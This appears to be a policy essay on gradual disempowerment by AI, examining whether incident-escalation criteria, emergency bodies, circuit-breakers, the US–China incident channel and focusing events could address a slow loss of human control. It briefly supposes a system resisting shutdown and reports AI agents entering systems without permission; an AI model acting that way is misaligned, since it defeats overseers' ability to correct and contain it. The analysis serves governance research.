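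In the stress test, the psychological-harm case did escalate. Each conversation was too minor to count on its own, but the pattern criterion allowed the assessors to group the conversations and judge their combined severity. The existing mechanism can apparently deal with at least one standing condition, so a sceptic could fairly ask why it should not deal with disempowerment too.

The paper's account of this verdict is not entirely consistent. The case escalated at the severity stage, which requires Level 4. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that when they applied the scale's quantified descriptions, neither this case nor the deepfakes reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. Presumably the assessors judged the harms severe when taken together. That was sensible, but another team could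 follow the same written criteria and discard the case.

Clustering also lets an official reach a verdict only once. The condition persists afterwards, and the criteria include no rule for whether she should escalate it again.

### Clustering cases in which nobody was harmed

The chatbot cluster included people who had suffered, and Gomez and colleagues mention hospitalisations and deaths. Clustering added up harms that were small, uncertain or scattered. But in much of gradual disempowerment, each case looks like a benefit, such as a town paying less for its buses. An assessor who added up ten thousand such cases by the usual method would find a large improvement.

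Some harms exist only in the total, even when no single decision causes noticeable harm. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic usually helps the patient, but millions of such prescriptions together breed bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. Laboratories discover this by testing bacteria for resistance, not by looking for a prescription that injured someone. A cluster of automation decisions would likewise need its own measure, such as how many tasks people could still take back, rather than a count of complaints.

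The pattern criterion could cover gradual loss of control up to a point. It includes technical, capability and contextual root causes, each with its own time window. Thousands of decisions to automate might share a technical cause if the buyers all used the same model, or a contextual one if they were all keeping up with competitors. But a window long enough to cover a thirty-year process would also cover nearly every use of software in that period, most of it harmless. Payroll programs, for example, replaced human clerks long ago, and few people feel less free as a result. The assessor would need a definition that separates dangerous dependence from ordinary convenience, and nobody has agreed on one.

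Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger depends on definitions, and that definitions depend on information somebody holds, so the trigger is useless if either is missing. They find that for most kinds of AI incident, developers hold the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. Evidence of disempowerment may be even harder to get. OpenAI can scan its chats for signs of mania, but it cannot see that a ministry has just lost the last official who could competently draft tax law, and the ministry may not have noticed either.

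Some parts of the process do harm identifiable people, and those incidents are easy to group together. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to bill hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom did not owe the money. A duty to combine related incidents could have exposed a scheme like that sooner, but it would have exposed only the errors. If the government had responded by building an accurate system, it would have fixed all the problems identified, and citizens might then have trusted the system with more.

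### An invented country

In a hypothetical country, human caseworkers decide all 2 million benefit claims a year, officials choose the state's suppliers, and government lawyers draft bills. Ten years later, AI decides 97% of the claims and awards 90% of public contracts by value. It also drafts nearly all legislation, and members of parliament read its summaries. Median household income has risen by 30%. Appeals against benefit decisions have fallen by half because there are fewer mistakes. Most of the caseworkers have retired, and the universities have closed the courses that trained them.

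The assessment never starts, because nobody has filed an incident. If an assessor filed the whole decade as a single incident, AI causation would be easy to establish, because AI does the ministries' work. The case would also be within scope, because no exclusion applies to civilian ministries.

The criterion for immediate escalation includes loss of control, but only a developer's loss of control over its system. Here the developers have full control, and their models do what the contracts specify. Voters and officials are losing control, which the criterion does not cover.

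Under the pattern criterion, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. She finds three planned, publicly announced procurements, which she could generously treat as incidents and group by their common cause, pressure to cut costs. She then has to name a harm. A catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT includes loss of human agency, so she may find a category, but the harm will not reach Level 4. Gomez and colleagues found that their severity scale could not properly register emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and a citizen's loss of understanding of the tax code is even harder to register.

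The criterion of cross-border spread is not met either, because the country could, at least formally, reverse its own policy without help from abroad. The criterion for irreversible harm comes closer to the problem. Gomez and colleagues have the assessor consider whether people can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. The country would struggle to restore society, because the caseworkers have gone and the courses have closed. But permanent damage counts only if it affects other countries, so this evidence, the strongest in the file, does not change the verdict. There has also been no near miss, so the assessor discards the case.

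Two changes to the story alter that result. In the first, thirty other countries also automate their ministries because each fears falling behind. No country can then easily turn back alone, so the assessor can argue for cross-border spread. If she could also get the harm rated severe, the case would escalate, and it would qualify again every day while the thirty countries kept governing this way.

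In the other, the benefit system fails for two days in year eight. Payments stop, and the ministry discovers that nobody on its staff can process a claim by hand. The supplier restores the service before anyone goes hungry. Because this is a near miss and other countries use the same product, the assessor can at last issue an alert. The governments that receive it would probably ask the supplier for a backup system, which would give them even less reason to train caseworkers.

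## What emergency bodies contribute when no emergency comes

An emergency body that is never activated still keeps records, employs people, holds legal powers and runs exercises. Governments pay for all of this even in years without an emergency, and some of it might help against a slow loss of human control.

### Records kept over many years

The simplest hope is that incident reports, taken together, will reveal a gradual loss of control. Officials would learn little from one report of a ministry whose staff could not process claims by hand, but forty such reports over fifteen years would look like a trend. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers some support for this. Public databases hold mostly high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents broadly and spot trends, and reporting requirements should add information about causes. For example, a draft of the EU's code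 of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident.

Slow harms seldom get into these records, though. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases that define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires the event to be "sudden". Harms that build up over years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear. The researchers chose not to treat incidents as symptoms of slower harms, such as a copyright violation as a sign that human artists' work is losing value, because that would have been speculation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably also undercounts growing dependence on AI, because such dependence rarely produces anything to report.

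The OECD's incident monitor uses a wider definition that includes a "series of events". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that people underreport AI harms so much that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. But a lower bound doesn't show how harm changes over time. If reports double in two years, the harm may have doubled, or twice as many people may be using AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that in one large database, the number of reports on an incident often depends on how active a single prolific contributor has been.

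A legal duty to report incidents would remove some of the noise in the counts, but the trend could still mislead. As AI systems improve, incidents could fall for twenty years while dependence on those systems rises. A more useful measure would be how long staff took to get a service running by hand after each failure, if organisations recorded it.

### Staff and contacts

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the London think tank Chatham House that governments and companies built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand. In a slow loss of control, no crisis prompts anyone to build a network, so one that isn't built in advance may never exist. Permanent staff are therefore more valuable when control is lost slowly than when it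 is lost quickly.

Emergency bodies may have the wrong staff for dealing with a gradual loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check their links with AI labs, deployers, vendors and allied regulators, who are the right contacts for a stolen model or a cyberattack. But for gradual loss of control, Chin places much of the risk management further downstream, in how society integrates AI and whether people's economic needs are met. That is work for labour and education ministries. An incident engineer could tell those ministries which public services run on the same supplier's model, which few other officials would know, but she would not hear that a university had closed its course for caseworkers.

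### How loss-of-control plans treat the slow case

Emergency planners also want powers to stop AI systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI worldwide, for decades if necessary. They would build it before anyone needs it and include options for shorter or narrower halts. With such a switch, a society that noticed its loss of control late could, in principle, still reverse it.

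Plans for using emergency powers mostly concern an AI system that has escaped its operators. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It finds that even for this case there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. It recommends a shared definition, mandatory reporting, regular exercises and protected channels for whistleblowers at AI companies. These channels might also help when control is lost gradually, because an employee could report that a client ministry had stopped checking the model's decisions.

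Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, exclude human disempowerment from their loss-of-control playbook because of its "uncertain nature". But they do describe a gradual build-up in which economic and strategic pressure leads society to give AI systems more resources and permissions, until it reaches a "state of vulnerability" where a malfunction or a misaligned system could cause a loss of control. Preparedness means holding that state in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, response plans and limits on deployment. Those limits could slow disempowerment as a side effect. But Stix and colleagues are trying to prevent the accident, so their plan would have succeeded if no accident happened, even in a country where people no longer decided anything.

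Not all planners imagine a sudden disaster. In its *Q&A* on warning shots, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly". But the *Q&A* still describes an operator losing control of a model.

### A circuit-breaker for slow capture

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes gradual disempowerment among the incidents he plans for. He plans responses only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly, not for those in which it would be impossible. He divides the costly cases into "adversarial" incidents, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and "accidental" ones, which have systemic causes. He classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, along with groups of AI agents that interact too fast for anyone to supervise.

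Adversarial incidents call for escalating measures that leaders authorise one by one. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that officials set up in advance and can quickly reset. He bases the idea on the rule that halts American stock trading when prices plunge and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. AI circuit-breakers would apply to a single facility, a country or the whole world.

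He justifies the split by arguing that an adversary adapts, whereas accidental dynamics stop once someone breaks the link between systems. This is true of a market crash in which programs sell because other programs are selling, but it applies poorly to gradual disempowerment. If a regulator switched off every insurer's claims model on Monday and restored them on Friday, the insurers would have the same reason to use them as before.

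A circuit-breaker also needs a trigger. The stock-market rule depends on a price and the reactor's on physical readings, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside his framework, so the slow case has neither a measurement nor a limit. He calls the slow, deeply entrenched kind of accidental loss "slow capture", in which people depend more on AI over the years while human competence and oversight decay. But he writes that circuit-breakers assume "things moving too fast or coupling too tightly", and slow capture is not fast, although it may involve tight coupling.

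Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit-breaker to default to disconnection, as a safety device should. A stock exchange can close for an afternoon without much harm, but disconnection may be the most dangerous setting for a country that runs its benefits, hospitals and tax collection on AI.

His rule for proportionate responses makes this worse. Under it, the harm that justifies a containment measure should be roughly as large as the harm the measure would do. Suppose switching off a benefits model for a month would delay 5% of payments in its second year of use and 97% in its twelfth. Leaving it on for another month would do almost no harm in either year. The switch-off would never be justified under the rule, and the gap between the two harms would widen as dependence deepened.

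*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes controllers who know they should take a system offline but refuse because revenue or essential services depend on it, or because they have staked their reputations on it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet lose effective control because it has no workable alternative.

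### The ability to work without AI

For a gradual loss of control, the useful part of Gruetzemacher's plan is the preparation that makes a shutdown survivable. He recommends securing food, medicine and power supplies so that leaders dare to authorise drastic measures. In a footnote, he limits this benefit to adversarial incidents, since circuit-breakers trip without anyone's permission. But the benefit seems to extend to slow capture, where nothing will trip by itself. A leader has to decide on a shutdown, and she is unlikely to choose one that her country cannot survive.

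Besides backup generators, the country would need people who can do the work. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the skills and confidence an organisation has lost by the time it removes an AI system, and warns that they do not return on their own. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who models the erosion of human agency, similarly argues that the loss of control could become irreversible because people offered control back might no longer know how to use it.

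There is some evidence that skills fade this way. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who worked with AI for 12 weeks. When the endoscopists stopped using it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, had fallen by 21%. In another study the paper cites, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without it, but students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline.

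Park and colleagues turn this into a model. H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. Setting ε to 0.01 lets complete beginners start learning. The second term is forgetting, at rate β, which grows with delegation.

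Park and colleagues conclude that once capability is near zero, removing the AI will not restore it on any practical timescale, but their equation implies that capability would recover, though slowly at first. If D drops to 0 and stays there, capability climbs from near zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, roughly twice the time it takes to go from half to nine-tenths. This recovery requires people to keep the AI switched off throughout and somebody to be left to teach them. A government that had closed the courses could not count on having teachers, and it would find it hard to keep the AI off while rivals kept theirs running.

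Retaining some skill is therefore much better than rebuilding it. In the simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI left them with 92% more capability than in the baseline, and periodic AI failures raised it 2.7-fold. These numbers are too uncertain to use as targets, because Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each field to a single observation, which they admit leaves no spare data to test the fit. But the direction of the effect agrees with the tutoring result. This is awkward for emergency bodies, because every outage they prevent also deprives people of practice at working without AI.

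British financial regulation already requires something similar. Firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that firms should apply this to AI and prepare fallbacks. Such a duty is useful even in years without an emergency, because staff rehearse. But it has two weaknesses as a safeguard against gradual loss of control. A lender might use a second company's model as its fallback and keep no human underwriters. And if the limit is measured only in hours of outage, it won't cover what Shelby calls silent degradation, in which a credit model answers every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse.

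### Practice in deciding together

Governments have begun to rehearse AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the United States, RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the president's top security officials, also during an acute crisis.

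Participants in emergency bodies presumably learn who has authority over what and how their colleagues reason, which would be useful whether a problem develops quickly or slowly. But officials who can agree on a response in an afternoon when a cyberattack is shutting down hospital systems may still keep postponing a decision about automated benefit claims, because it has no deadline.

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to testing joint action. They wanted to identify government capabilities that would be useful across many possible AI crises, without guessing which crisis is most likely. They collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each scenario, raters asked whether a capability was applicable, whether a government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace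 it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The final ranking depends on a decision rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring.

International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing deployed AI systems ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. Coordination apparently helps in almost every scenario but seldom changes the course of the crisis.

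In this small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe their ranking as tentative. Their choice of scenarios is a bigger problem for applying the results to gradual loss of control. Where possible, they preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins, a point on which they cite Kulveit and colleagues. This is sensible for a study of crisis response, but a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes, so the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the scores, as they acknowledge. Joint action therefore ranks high mainly for problems that resemble emergencies.

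More raters would not fix this, because the procedure depends on a moment of crisis. For each capability, raters look for the earliest point at which the scenario has created a need, the action could reach its target, and a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act. In a slow loss of control, the last condition might never be met. Raters would then have no point at which to score joint action, however much good it might do. One scenario in the pilot, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest that it may not be a problem of acute response. The same could be true of gradual disempowerment.

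The better argument for joint action is that no country can easily stop automating alone, so officials who already know and trust their foreign counterparts have an advantage. They would still be asking for something harder than help with a cyberattack, because every government gains when an attack ends, but each would have to give up growth or military strength to limit automation.

Emergency bodies give governments useful contacts, records and practice in making joint decisions, but these help with a slow problem only after someone else has noticed it and persuaded governments to act. A fallback staffed by people helps even if nobody notices the problem. For example, a caseworker who decides every fifth claim by hand keeps her skill, and her ministry still depends on her a little.

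## Events inside a slow process as openings for action

A shocking event can persuade governments to act on a slow problem faster than years of argument can. A gradual loss of control would probably include some shocking events, even if no single one amounted to the whole problem. How much these events helped would depend on what people thought they were about.

### Focusing events, warning signs and creeping crises

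The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a theory of how problems get onto a government's agenda. In that theory, problems, policy proposals and politics run as separate "streams", and change becomes possible when somebody joins them during a brief window of opportunity. Worsening statistics can open a window, but they often need a push, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

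Thomas Birkland later narrowed the idea to something researchers could measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his 1997 definition of a "potential" focusing event, which has five elements:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm may come.
- The harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

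Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract.

A warning sign is evidence that something worse may follow, whether or not anyone pays attention to it. A ministry that discovers none of its staff can process a claim by hand has a warning sign, but the discovery becomes a focusing event only if the public hears about it. Conversely, a fake video of a president could dominate the news for a week and reveal almost nothing about how much control people retain.

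The term "creeping crisis" refers to the whole slow process. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Precursor events foreshadow it, attention to it varies, and authorities do not deal with it adequately. They distinguish it from chronic problems such as poverty because it is new, uncertain and capable of mobilising a whole society. Gradual disempowerment would fit this definition if it is happening.

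Two of their examples show how a single event can draw attention to a creeping crisis. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had warned about organised crime for years, but politicians did not make it a priority until someone murdered the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in 2019. The connection between each death and the wider crisis was obvious, because Hudson's illness had a name and Wiersum was representing a witness against a gang leader.

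Other events make a creeping crisis harder to stop. Boin and colleagues warn that when authorities deal effectively with an early symptom, attention may fade while the threat keeps growing. A society may also, they write, recognise a creeping crisis but choose to live with it and treat only its occasional outbreaks, because people depend on the conditions that cause it. Their examples are cheap antibiotics and big data, and AI would be an even clearer one.

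### How often disasters change policy

Some events change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in the US Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field.

Getting a problem onto the agenda is easier than changing policy, though. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings attract enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem. Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. But as of that autumn, it had paid for tests, wages and loans without changing the institutions that might prevent another pandemic.

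Researchers who compare many disasters, rather than a few famous ones, find even less effect. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares the disasters that 85 countries suffered in 2007–2011 with later changes in their disaster-risk reduction policies. Most countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters reported slightly less of it. The governments graded themselves, so the scores may be generous, but this could hide a strong effect only if the hardest-hit countries generally inflated their scores less than the others did.

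Climate policy is a closer parallel to gradual disempowerment, because each flood or heatwave is a symptom of a slow process. In *Extreme weather and climate policy*, Rowan found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that would cut emissions in samples covering 1990 to 2018. According to *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022), he looked for reforms in the three years after each event and did not find even relatively easy measures such as new climate funding. *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action* (Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no shift in political attention to environmental policy after extreme weather in nine European countries.

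The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* describes a study by Lauri Peterson that found little general improvement in climate policy after disasters, but did find a response in highly functioning democracies. Voters in these countries would also have the best chance of reversing a loss of influence, provided they acted while their institutions still worked.

Timing limits what even a strong event can achieve. The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which "alarmed discovery" gives way to boredom as people realise what a solution would cost. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft by Birkland (2019), explains how both sides use this cycle. Advocates rush to attach their proposals to the event, while opponents slow the process down until the discussion turns to costs. Opponents of limits on automation would find this easy, because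 the costs would appear in next year's budget and the benefits might not appear for decades.

### Whether people would blame the slow cause

*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how much of each country's population extreme weather had affected. Exposure to five of the seven kinds of event did not predict support for climate policy. Exposure to wildfires and heavy rain did, in opposite directions, but neither association remained after further checks. Believing that climate change had made such events worse did predict support.

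This is a correlation, and people who already favour climate policy may be more willing to blame climate change for a flood. The exposure figures also cover whole countries, so they do not show whether any particular respondent's house flooded. But the result fits the examples of Hudson and Wiersum, in which the link to the larger problem was obvious.

The survey also suggests that blaming climate change does not ensure strong support for every measure against it. Respondents' average score for blaming climate change was 3.8 out of 5, but only 29% strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, compared with 82% for protecting forests and land. A public that blamed automation for its loss of influence might similarly support a right to speak to a human official but reject the taxes needed to pay for those officials.

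A slow loss of control could produce several kinds of focusing event, including a sudden wave of layoffs. If a dozen banks dismissed most of their back-office staff in the same month, the layoffs would meet every part of Birkland's definition. Many people would blame AI, rightly or not, but they would mostly see a loss of income. Severance pay and benefits would help the workers but would not restore the leverage they had when an employer needed them. Retraining might restore some of it, if it led to jobs that AI would not soon replace.

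A government might also find that it cannot explain its own decisions. Suppose a judge orders a benefits ministry to justify 3,000 refusals, and officials admit in court that they do not know why their model made them. This comes closer to the slow process itself, because citizens and officials no longer understand how the state treats people. But newspapers would probably report it as a software scandal. The ministry could then buy a model that attaches a fluent explanation to every refusal, and the judge might accept these explanations even though officials understood no more than before.

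The alarm would be greater if the court could not explain its AI-written judgments, since people expect judges to give reasons. An appeal court might order human judges to rehear the cases. If too few judges were left to do so, the public would see how much the court depended on AI, and new software could not hide that.

A failed attempt to switch a system off could take two forms. If the system resisted, everyone would notice, but they would see a rogue machine, and governments would work on containing it. If it shut down as instructed and officials restarted it two days later because pension payments had stopped, the event would be almost perfect evidence of dependence on the system. But it would also look like an ordinary outage, and the minister who ordered the shutdown might lose her job for causing it, which would discourage her successor from trying again.

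These are guesses about how people would react, but in each case the most natural remedy deals with the visible failure and leaves the dependence in place. Several events close together might create a better opening, since research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that opportunities for policy change come more from accumulated experience than from single events. Someone would still have to present the events in banking, the courts and pensions as parts of the same problem.

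### The incidents of 2026

The US–China incident channel is a partial test of whether events during a slow process lead to action, because it followed a run of alarming AI news. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that American and Chinese officials had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. Officials told the newspaper that the discussions were prompted by the release of Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model that had alarmed both governments. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems.

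AI agents then entered systems without permission in incidents involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel.

The officials' statements are decent evidence that Mythos led to the renewed talks. The later incidents came before the agreement, but that proves little about whether they caused it. The White House already wanted a channel in May, when a senior official said it hoped to use the leaders' meeting to start discussing one, so the two governments might have agreed on it in September anyway. The incidents may have made agreement easier, sped it up, or merely given both leaders a good way to explain it.

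The idea of a channel also long predated the alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about an AI "red phone" at a meeting near San Francisco in 2023. When the resulting talks began in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. But Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the incoming Trump team did not seem particularly interested in continuing the dialogue, and that this had changed only in the few weeks before the article.

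Kingdon's theory explains this sequence well. The alarm was new, but the proposal had been available for three years, and a summit gave politicians an occasion to adopt it. Officials who need a response quickly tend to choose one that somebody has already worked out. In May 2026, they had a proposal for a hotline but no comparable proposal for keeping human staff able to run a ministry, so it is hard to see how the same alarm could have led them to adopt one.

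A channel for reporting incidents was also a sensible response to the events, since Mythos had raised the prospect of break-ins and some later happened. Neither country's published terms mention dependence on AI, but that is hardly the negotiators' fault, because a break-in shows little about how many decisions people have handed over to AI.

Somebody could have used the Medicare incident to ask whether staff could have kept paying for treatment if Medicare had needed to shut down its automated systems for a month. The incident did not prompt that question by itself, but for a few weeks officials might have been willing to consider it.

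### Chatham House's argument for preparing

Two months before the report about Mythos, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that an AI crisis could make international rules possible. They attribute the present deadlock to incentives. The United States and China want national advantage, middle powers want growth, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. A crisis could make inaction so damaging that governments would accept what they now refuse. They stress that crises are not desirable, and that a crisis without preparation may produce bad rules.

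In the Chatham House case studies, the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international oversight and capital rules because it hurt all the major economies at once and because central banks and regulators were already in place to respond. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and led Britain to reorganise its cyber response, but it produced very little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it did not lead to robust international arrangements for handling similar threats.

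From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues infer that an event is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, people trust the relevant experts, and some institution already coordinates the field. Three cases are weak evidence for four conditions, and all three were unusually large disasters. But the conditions are plausible, and they help explain why the average flood does so little to produce lasting rules.

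Gradual disempowerment meets none of the conditions well. People dispute whether it is happening. Countries that automate faster may gain at the expense of the rest, at least for a while. No profession is a recognised authority on how much influence citizens retain. The problem also spans labour, culture, courts and defence, and no institution is responsible for all of them.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a crisis that would be a better opening for action, in which several major AI providers fail at the same time and disrupt banks, hospitals and food distribution around the world. Everyone would notice, every heavily automated country would suffer, and the resulting inquiry would examine dependence on AI. Governments might respond by requiring each ministry to have a second supplier. They might also require ministries to keep people who can do the work themselves, but probably only if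 somebody had drafted that rule beforehand.

The obvious objection is that this plan fails if no crisis comes. Treaties prepared for one would go unused while people continued to lose influence. A crisis might also come too late for recovery, or hurt one country so much more than others that its rivals saw an opportunity. Wilkinson and colleagues can answer that they want governments to prepare, not to wait. However, a minister who expects a crisis to make reform easy has a good excuse to avoid a difficult reform this year.

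Chatham House recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements, and its best example partly answers the objection. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. In this account, political alignment finally led to its adoption, and no disaster was necessary. A draft rule on human fallbacks could likewise be useful after an election or a change in public opinion. The hard part would be keeping the draft up to date and retaining the people who understand it.

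### A published finding as the event

If no suitable disaster occurs, a report might attract attention instead. The discovery of the ozone hole, announced in 1985, shows that a scientific finding can alarm governments. Publication is sudden, can reveal future harm, and can reach ministers and the public on the same morning. But a finding about the whole of society has no concentrated group of victims, and an annual report is not rare.

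Birkland would probably not count a single striking number as a focusing event. In his 2019 draft, he proposes keeping the term for unexpected events in a particular time and place that the main participants could not have planned to their own advantage. Kingdon's broader version includes symbols, such as the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine that came to stand for rising healthcare costs. Such symbols work because they sum up something people already sense vaguely. If Christiano is right that many people would have a vague sense of losing control, a striking number could become such a symbol.

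Mythos partly supports this. According to the officials, its debut was enough to restart talks between two rival governments, so what it revealed about future harm mattered before the summer's incidents. But Mythos was one product from one company, and people feared a sudden attack. A report that human officials decided 41% of benefit claims this year, down from 44% last year, would give governments no single product, company or sudden threat to respond to.

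DeLeo and colleagues suggest where such a report might still have an effect. They place indicators and focusing events on a continuum, because a measurement that worsens very fast can draw attention much as a disaster does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people paid more attention to round numbers, such as 100,000 deaths, than to the cases in between. Slower indicators can also lead to modest action. Avian influenza never infected more than about 120 people a year after 2003, but fear of a pandemic led American policymakers to revisit their emergency structures and the liability rules for vaccines.

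That response depended on health agencies already counting cases and on experts who could explain what a pandemic would do. It also prepared for a future emergency, which wins support more easily than limiting something people like using. If researchers found that most ministries could no longer operate without AI, governments might similarly agree to pay for drills and backup staff. They would be less likely to agree to automate more slowly, unless the researchers could also say what people would lose by a particular date.

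## Whether emergency bodies create false reassurance

False reassurance occurs when people become less vigilant about a risk because an institution exists, even though that institution does not cover the risk. An emergency body might make officials less inclined to look for slow problems, and a government cannot act on a slow problem unless somebody keeps looking for it.

Doctors also worry about false reassurance in cancer screening. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* describes patients who developed bowel cancer after a negative test result, which they had taken as "an all clear". The screening materials had told them to watch for symptoms between tests, but only some patients acknowledged this, and only after more thought.

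It is easy to confuse false reassurance with other reasons for doing little:

- **Justified reassurance:** a minister worries less about AI cyberattacks because a hotline really does make them less dangerous.
- **Moral hazard:** people take more risk because someone else bears the cost. A ministry might automate faster if it expected a foreign response team to rescue it from any failure.
- **Plain neglect:** nobody thinks about the slow loss of control, and nobody would have done so if the hotline had never existed.

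A minister in any of these positions may understand perfectly well what the hotline covers. Correcting her beliefs about it would then change nothing.

### The argument and its weak points

The case against emergency bodies has three premises and a conclusion:

- An emergency body for AI exists.
- People take it to cover AI risk in general.
- It covers only events.
- Therefore, effort on gradual disempowerment falls below what it would have been without the body.

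The US–China channel is an emergency body whose published terms mention only incidents. It is less clear that people misunderstand what it covers. Most voters have probably never heard of the channel, so it cannot reassure them. Officials, legislators and the foundations that fund research are more likely to know about it. Some of them could be misled because experts use "loss of control" both for a model that escapes its operators and for a society that slowly stops governing itself. Bessent also mentioned keeping human judgement in command when he spoke about the channel, and a busy legislator could easily conclude that it covers both problems.

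The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. People could misunderstand what the body does and still work just as hard on gradual disempowerment. Governments now do so little about gradual disempowerment that a hotline can hardly reduce their efforts. Any loss would be difficult to detect because it would consist of research that nobody commissioned and laws that nobody drafted.

### What happens behind a levee

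Researchers have long studied a similar problem on flood plains, which geographers call the levee effect. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it. A flood too large for the levee then destroys houses where it would once have covered fields.

The increase in building is well documented. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, combined a national database of American levees with decades of annual land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after each levee's construction. Growth accelerated by 62% on the protected flood plains and by 29% in the surrounding counties. *A Flood of Construction*, by Georgic and Klaiber (2022), used a stricter design, comparing the change in building after a new levee with the change in areas that had none. It found that levees raised the rate of residential development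 by more than 50%, an effect that lasted for decades but faded.

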